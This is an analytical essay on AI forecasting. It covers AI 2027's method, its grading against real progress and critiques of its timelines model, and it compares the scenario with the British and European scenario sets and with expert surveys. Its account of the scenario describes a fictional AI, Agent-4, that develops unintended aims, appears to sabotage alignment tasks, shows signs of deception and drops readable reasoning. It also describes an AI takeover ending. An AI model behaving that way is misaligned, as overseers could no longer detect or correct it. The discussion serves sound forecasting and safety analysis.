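Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, covering 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project says it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. The project lists four successful predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT came out: chain-of-thought (models writing out their reasoning before they answer), better results from spending more computing power on each answer, sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also judged the older scenario favourably in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents the new one as the promised sequel.

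Both verdicts come from people who worked on the sequel, and a list of successes doesn't show how good the 2021 forecast was overall. To judge that, someone would have to count all its checkable claims, including the wrong ones, and find out how many of them other well-informed people already expected. Predicting expensive training runs is less impressive if everyone who followed the field expected them too. The prediction of export controls seems the best of the four, because the controls depended on a political decision.

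### How the authors built the scenario

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

Working forwards like this makes a writer keep track of what has already happened. OpenBrain can run only as many copies of its model as its chips allow, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is limited to smuggled chips, older chips it can buy, and chips made in China. Soares had asked for this kind of check when he called for a full description of one hopeful world. But mistakes in one period carry over into the next.

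About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also informed the story. In an exercise, 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out how AGI might develop. Participants have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes this as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that the games differ in whether the AI follows human intentions and whether China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

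The exercises could therefore help predict what governments and companies might do once a superhuman coder exists, but not whether or when one will exist, because every player has to assume it. For that, AI 2027 relied on separate research supplements about when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would go afterwards, and what goals the systems might have. The project also commissioned independent forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch (2025) later pointed out that its forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, a large disagreement that a single story can't show.

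The scenario has two endings, which branch in October 2027. By then a whistleblower has leaked a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's best system, may be misaligned, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 and AI eventually takes over. The authors wrote that ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the "slowdown" ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Because the second ending assumes a good outcome, readers shouldn't treat the two as equally probable forecasts. The authors didn't recommend the choices in either ending, and they left their policy advice for later work.

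### The most likely year and the middle year

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project corrected this in a note at the top of the page, explaining that 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

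A forecaster's most likely year and median year can be years apart. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a superhuman coder an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives only a 26% chance that the coder will exist by the end of that year. Her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. Lifland was in roughly this position. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028.

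AI 2027 does, however, use roughly its authors' median guess for how fast AI advances during 2027, from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything. They thought this could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. The story therefore combines an early start with a middling speed. Like the forecaster's ten-step story about ratings, it is also one of a great many possible paths, as its authors said.

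The misreading persisted anyway. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about their newer forecasts contained substantial errors. Their complaint is fair, but the title of *AI 2027* does include a year. In August 2026 they acknowledged that their supplements implied they were allowing for political and other non-technical delays, although some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

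### From automated coding to faster research

The scenario centers on a feedback loop in which AI systems that write code speed up AI research, and the research produces better systems that speed it up further. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

| Date in the story | Main system | Multiplier |
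|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to these methods and the other half to using more computing power, which grows at its normal rate throughout. A multiplier of 10 would therefore make total progress (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast, and the scenario gives a figure of about 5.

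Computing power also limits the multiplier. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce only quadruples the pace of research, partly because researchers still have to run experiments and the number of chips is limited. The multiplier rises further when the company trains Agent-3 in its weaker skills, such as deciding which experiments are worth doing.

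Outsiders can check the start of this chain fairly well against new measurements of AI capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The scenario cites METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability.

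It is harder to tell whether better coding speeds up a company's research. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later surveyed its own technical staff, and their median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if the staff were right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because faster coding doesn't produce more chips for experiments.

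In the last part of the chain, Agent-4 develops aims that its developers didn't intend, because training rewards it for success at difficult tasks and can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. This is much the same failure story as the one about human raters, set in September 2027. The company's researchers can't settle whether Agent-4 really has such aims. They find that adding noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them, and that probes inside the network register thoughts of deception, but both signs have innocent explanations. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* remarked that the group can rigorously grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

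### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on pace.

A pace of 65% means that events moved at 65% of the story's speed, not that 65% of the predictions came true. In the simplest case, the grader finds when the story reaches today's real value, then divides the time it took in the story by the time it took in reality. Suppose a company's revenue in the story rises steadily from $10 billion to $20 billion over a year, and the real figure after a year is $16.5 billion. The story reaches $16.5 billion after 0.65 of a year, so the pace is 65%.

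The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, or 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while companies in the story reached that valuation in June. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace, although the estimate for the largest training run was very uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from AI 2027's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

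The estimated effect of AI on research speed progressed most slowly, at 17% of the predicted pace. One of the authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the authors thought in April 2025 that AI was already making research 20% faster, and predicted that this would rise to 50%. They later decide that the true speed-up was 5% at the start and is 25% now. That is a rise of 20 points, two thirds of the 30 they predicted. But measured from their original 20%, the rise is only 5 points, or 17% of the prediction. In a separate reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it really wished it had better estimates of this quantity.

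The overall figure also depends on how the graders average the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%. That is sensible, since most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but the choice considerably affects the dates they derive from the pace.

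They calculate new dates by dividing the time from publication to each event in the story by 0.65. The story's fastest period begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. Superintelligence arrives in the story in December 2027, 32 months after publication, and the same calculation gives about 49 months, or May 2029. They therefore gave a range of late 2027 to mid-2029, then moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

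They also checked the text sentence by sentence. AI 2027 had predicted that advertisements would present AI agents as personal assistants and that the agents would struggle to find users, and they judged this correct. It had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but they decided that the real leader was ahead by two months at most. They admitted that some passages had already been true when they wrote them. A reader objected that the scenario says companies will update their models "frequently" without saying how often, so almost any schedule could count as correct.

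In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again. The AI Futures Project now put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. The grading method had also changed since February, so the difference can't be attributed purely to faster AI progress. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began to estimate separately how publicly available and internal systems affect research.

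They called the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and pours resources into them. They said they would probably have heard by now if this had happened. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was closer, as a comparison on one capability index gave a gap of about seven months.

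Grading a story by its pace makes it hard to prove wrong, because almost any prediction that hasn't come true can be counted as late. For example, the authors write that China "has not yet" woken up. Their method includes a check for whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't say in advance what would count as veering off. Someone who wanted a stricter test could name a few events from the story that should happen in order, and treat the scenario as wrong if they happen out of order or if a later one happens without the earlier ones.

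### Five months ahead?

In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants.

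In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with the scenario. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they meant a system good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

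A scenario can be both behind schedule and ahead of it, because the August grade averaged many measures and the November comparison looked at one link in the chain. That link had scored worst in February, when the authors had little evidence except surveys and their own estimates. A long investigation inside a company is much better evidence, but it covers only one company, and the authors published their reaction quickly and warned that it might contain errors. The AI commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

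Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data released by OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He argues that real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI systems can handle only much shorter pieces of it. He says the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Naam measures the length of job a system can finish by itself, while METR measures how quickly a company's models improve. They could both be right if people working with AI assistants can speed up research a lot before the assistants can do long projects alone. In the scenario, however, the pace of improvement and the length of job AI can finish alone rise together.

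Better measurements may not arrive soon. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The fault in the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized how AI 2027 calculated the arrival date of the superhuman coder. In one version of the model, time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve and that its shape practically determined the predicted date.

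The arithmetic shows why. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A system that starts at one hour gets there in 11 doublings, or about 34 months. A system that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, needs nearly 23 doublings but takes only about 46 months, so it arrives just one year later. If every doubling took five months, it would arrive almost five years later.

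titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not show what their model actually produced, and complained that readers would take an elaborate simulation for stronger evidence than it was.

The AI 2027 team conceded a good deal. In July 2025 they revised the forecast, moving its median a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were saying that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards. Lifland added that he had distrusted the old model from the start and was glad he had set his own median later than the model's to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

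They then added two other methods, one based on revenue and another on how much AI speeds up coding. A simple version of the coding method starts with Kokotajlo's estimate in August 2026 that AI was doubling programmers' speed, a gain equal to 1 times their speed without AI. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.04 times as fast in August 2026, which he considered something like a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

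All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. But anyone who doubts the result can at least see which of the calculation's three numbers to change.

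### Why detail persuades

Some critics dismissed the scenario as science fiction. When Jasmine Sun put this to Kokotajlo in an interview, he replied that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while he had been trying to guess what would happen. He said Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more engaging, but the events were the authors' best guess.

Even an honest story can leave a reader too convinced, and experiments on the conjunction rule suggest how strong the effect can be. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the more detailed description, which can't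 be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

People made the same mistake when they had money at stake. In another experiment, students chose one of several colour sequences to bet on, and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, so it could never appear unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one, presumably because it contained more green and looked more like what the die would produce.

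In the experiment closest to scenario writing, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, when it could only have made the forecast less likely. No analyst saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone reading a single scenario also sees only one version.

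The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Kahneman and Tversky had described this tendency in 1982 as the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture what leads up to it. AI 2027 makes many events easy to picture. When China steals Agent-2 in the story, about 25 servers each leak about 4% of a three-terabyte file, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and the theft takes less than two hours. This detail shows that the writers had considered whether such a theft is feasible, but it may also make readers more confident that one will happen.

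These were short questions, and most of the subjects were students, so we can't infer from the results how much a reader of a long scenario overestimates its chances. But they do suggest that thinking in counts instead of percentages reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for the combination. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, 25% gave a higher number for the combination. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 futures and estimate in how many of them China steals a leading model by February 2027, then in how many of those the American government responds with cyberattacks. This is close to the sampling that Christiano described in the mainline dispute.

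The second ending gives readers little protection against this effect, because the story follows a single path until October 2027. Neither ending has AI systems still struggling with long programming projects in 2032. The AI Futures Project defends the detail for other reasons. It says that writing out the whole story made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and that much of the value would have been lost if they had simply written that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Both points seem right, but they describe how the detail helped the people who wrote the story.

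### What other researchers could use

Other people, including some who think the scenario is wrong, have used it as a reference point. Naam could say how far the data from inside OpenAI fell short of the forecast because its authors had published a curve to compare it with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey that it says helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) went through the argument more than a year after the scenario was published, covering the growth of time horizons, the number of competing companies, what the systems would want and whether they would kill anyone.

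Graders of AI 2027 found that real progress had run at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace, but many of the scenario's critics would have been further off in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts had all expected AI to develop more slowly than it did, and that mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic.

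The authors also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. David Abecassis, who had given them early feedback, wrote an alternate branch. A dated story makes this easier, because a critic can accept it up to a particular month and continue differently from there. Vaniver had complained that he couldn't tell which claims other researchers actually expected to come true, whereas AI 2027 states which ones its authors expected, and when.

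People can start to treat a shared example as the expected outcome, though. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his response to the November forecasts, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that, and also if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

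The most useful disagreement named in AI 2027 may be about how AI systems reason. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's models stop writing out their thoughts in English and begin passing much richer information through their own networks, in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 predicts that this will become worthwhile by April 2027. It also says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A sceptic who rejects the race ending can therefore dispute one dated technical prediction, which AI companies could settle by saying how their models reason.

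## Several scenarios or a distribution in place of one story

AI 2027 follows a single path until its final branch. A researcher who thinks that unwise can write several stories, as Wack did at Shell, or drop stories and put probabilities on dates and outcomes.

### Five futures for British officials

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for AI by the end of the decade. The office builds them from six "critical uncertainties", important factors that are hard to predict, and scores each factor from 1 to 5 in each scenario. Whether a high score is good depends on the factor. A 5 on security means that AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, while a 5 on labour displacement means that they replace large numbers of workers. The scores are also relative, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than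 today's.

The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios, which the office wrote in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption, because firms can use a lot of AI without dismissing many people. It also rewrote the old scenarios, merged two of them and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

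| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The office's charts differ from these scores by about a point in a few places.)

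Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, firms limit what AI may do and the economy changes little. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best private ones, which spreads the benefits but also helps criminals. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker can. People stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad. The scenarios in each pair have the same capability score, so a reader can compare them to see how much the outcome depends on other factors. Take-Off resembles the race ending of AI 2027, including the leaked memo about a system that may be working against its developers.

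The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any of these futures is. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. It also leaves action by the UK government out of the scenarios, so that officials can add their own policy and ask what would change.

It suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to what they would have to do now. In policy stress testing, they check one policy against all five stories. The third exercise adds a shock, such as an agreed safety check that turns out not to work, or unexpected worldwide support for safety standards.

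Suppose a department wants to help office workers who lose their jobs to AI retrain for other office jobs. In Slow Burn, few people would need the scheme. It could do well in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs involve integrating and overseeing AI. But in Transformation Economy, only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and the new jobs mostly call for manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The scheme would then train people for work that is disappearing. The department can see this problem from the scenarios alone, but to decide how much of its budget to move, it would need to know how likely each scenario is.

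The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios, using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that health care has to decide how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That may well be right, but it implies that the two slower futures are too unlikely, or too undemanding, to plan for. When scenario writers decline to give probabilities, users have to supply their own and may not notice that they are doing so.

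### Five stories with ten endings

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five stories called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. The stories differ mainly in whether progress levels off or becomes rapid because AI speeds up AI research, and in whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

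In Plateau, a company called FrontierAI stakes its future on an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new system disappoints, investors leave, and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a group of researchers removes its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments. A reader would be unlikely to guess from the two variables alone that technical success leads to the worse ending.

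These stories are closer in form to AI 2027 than the British ones are. They run period by period and include government actions, such as a US ban on releasing large open-weight models and Europe's retaliation. An official can't simply insert her own policy, as she can with the British set, but she can see how other governments might respond to a policy.

To choose its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine that it thought reasonably independent of each other, such as whether AI can triple the speed of AI research and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that it thought would not occur together. For example, it thought an AI arms race would not happen unless AI could automate research. Excluding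 one such pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures and revised them with the help of 20 experts.

As the number of factors grows, there are soon too many combinations to check by hand. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues reduced 15,116,544 combinations of 14 factors to four scenarios by surveying experts and using a computer to find clusters in their answers. This is less arbitrary than choosing scenarios by hand, but the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

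The Centre for Future Generations also considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. Its advisers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, so a rapid take-off in both AI 2027 and the Centre's scenarios does not represent two independent opinions.

### What a median date leaves out

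Some forecasters give a probability distribution without a story. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AGI that the institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It surveyed a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records.

A commercially available system met the definition only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it could outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists had to estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

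The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

If one person held all these views, she would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and AGI by 2065 a probability of 60%. The year by which she thought AGI was as likely as not would therefore fall between those dates, not in 2050. This is a simplification, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date. The 2050 date also contradicts AI 2027 less sharply than it seems to, because a system could automate AI research, or most office work, decades before it outperformed strong professionals in every occupation.

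The question also mixes forecasts about AI and about what other panelists will think. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, found an error involving a question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. The institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the final figure is much higher than the medians, that alone won't show that the panel forecasts badly, since half of all results should exceed a well-judged median. A run of misses in the same direction would be more worrying.

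A distribution also shows how opinions change. Nine months earlier, the panel had rated how important AI was likely to be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Readers can learn very little from the numbers about why things happen or in what order. One forecaster might choose 2050 because she expects steady progress. Another might think that AI is equally likely to automate its own research by 2035 or to stall until after 2065, in which case any year in between, including 2050, could serve as the median. The 25% and 75% points would reveal this difference, but not whether a reliable way to align such systems arrives before the systems do, or whether one company has them or five. Separate forecasts for each of these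 questions would still not show which outcomes can occur together. In the earlier example of the three possible worlds, each property was likely on its own, but no world had all three.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panelists wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three surveys, but an official who is told only the median gets none of these explanations.

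### When one precaution makes another danger worse

In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gave a more practical reason for considering several futures. He worries that measures against one very bad outcome of AGI's arrival can make another worse. The outcomes he considers include terrorists or hackers misusing AI, systems escaping human control, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand.

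The clearest conflict is over who should have access to the best models. Somebody who expects a terrorist to use AI to build a bioweapon will want to restrict these models to the government and a few trusted organisations. But if the main danger is that a small group takes control of the country, the same restriction gives that group a large advantage over the journalists, legislators and citizens who might stop it. Barak thinks access restrictions could be a mistake in cybersecurity as well, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents installing updates and watching its network day and night.

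If things go badly, Barak expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, leaving the best systems only to AI companies and the national security services. China stops releasing its models and begins a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first. Someone planning only for terrorism might have recommended the restriction that helps start this war.

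Barak works for a company that sells access to AI, and his preference for wide access suits its interests, although he says the opinions are his own. The conflict he describes is still real, and a reader who thinks bioterrorism much more likely than a seizure of power could accept his account of it and still favour the restriction. Barak would let companies block dangerous biological questions while better defences are developed. He also lists steps he thinks would help in most of the bad futures, including better alignment research, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, laws against AI surveillance, and giving strong AI to the bodies that oversee government.

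### Two plans and two futures

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose a government's mainline scenario is one where terrorist misuse is the main danger. Plan A restricts the best models to approved users. It is worth 10 on the mainline but 0 off it, where the harm from concentrating power cancels out its benefits. Plan B puts the same effort into checking DNA orders and strengthening oversight, and is worth 7 on the mainline and 5 off it.

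| | On the mainline | Off the mainline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Plan B | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If the government plans only for the mainline, it will choose A, because 10 is more than 7. If it weighs both futures, it needs the probability of the mainline, *p*. The expected value of A is 10*p*, and the expected value of B is 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*. A is better only when

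10*p* > 5 + 2*p*, or *p* > 0.625.

So the government should choose B unless it gives the mainline a probability above 62.5%. Few detailed stories are that likely, and the forecaster's ten-step story about human ratings had a probability of only 11%. But a plan may also work in futures that only resemble the mainline. By the earlier arithmetic, there was about a 68% chance that the future would differ from her story in at most two steps. If a plan like A still worked in all of those futures, it would be the better choice, with an expected value of about 6.8 against 6.4 for B. The government should ask how far events can depart from the story before the plan stops working, as well as how likely the story is.

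A government that can't agree on *p* could instead minimise its largest regret, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. B achieves 3 less than A on the mainline, and A achieves 5 less than B off it. The largest regret is therefore 3 with B and 5 with A, so a government using this rule would choose B.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it ignores probabilities. It would pick B even if the mainline were 99% likely, when A would be worth 9.9 in expectation and B about 7. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the futures. Suppose someone adds a third, in which A is worth 9 and B is worth 1. B's largest regret is now 8, while A's is still 5, so the rule switches to A, even if the new future has only a one-in-a-million chance.

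### Hard to prove wrong

A set of scenarios is hard to prove wrong, whereas AI 2027 can at least be checked against what happens. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, or to move from one to another, and almost any outcome would fit that description.

Parts of these sets can still be tested. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau story, progress has levelled off by late 2026, so METR's finding in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up counts against it. The slower British stories can't be tested this way until after 2028, when progress in them slows. Anything that all the stories in a set have in common is also, in practice, a forecast. The Government Office for Science says outright that AI capabilities will continue to increase. It also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced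 AI, although in its Open Frontier story many companies and countries compete at that level. It therefore seems to consider Open Frontier less likely than the others, at least in this respect, but doesn't give it a lower probability.

The stories may also leave out what actually happens. In the British set, adoption scores 4 or 5 whenever capability is 3 or higher. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could have low adoption, for example if laws or high costs limit its use, but none of the five stories describes this. The only story with a 5 on capability has a 1 on security, so officials can't use the set to examine a future in which AI far surpasses people and behaves as intended. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it found the misuse stories more relevant to policy, not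 because it thought these futures unlikely. An official using its set to consider a ban on such models would therefore not see the future in which the ban is least needed.

Like the Hudson Institute, people who use scenarios reply that scenarios aren't predictions. The British office expects departments to write their own versions, and its exercise with shocks is meant to cover events outside the five stories. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) argues that scenarios aid discussion. The organisation planned a workshop for July 2026 where unions, companies and campaigners would work through a slow and a fast version of 2030. It wanted them to discuss concrete futures instead of debating probabilities in the abstract, and to find "no-regrets" actions worth taking in either case.

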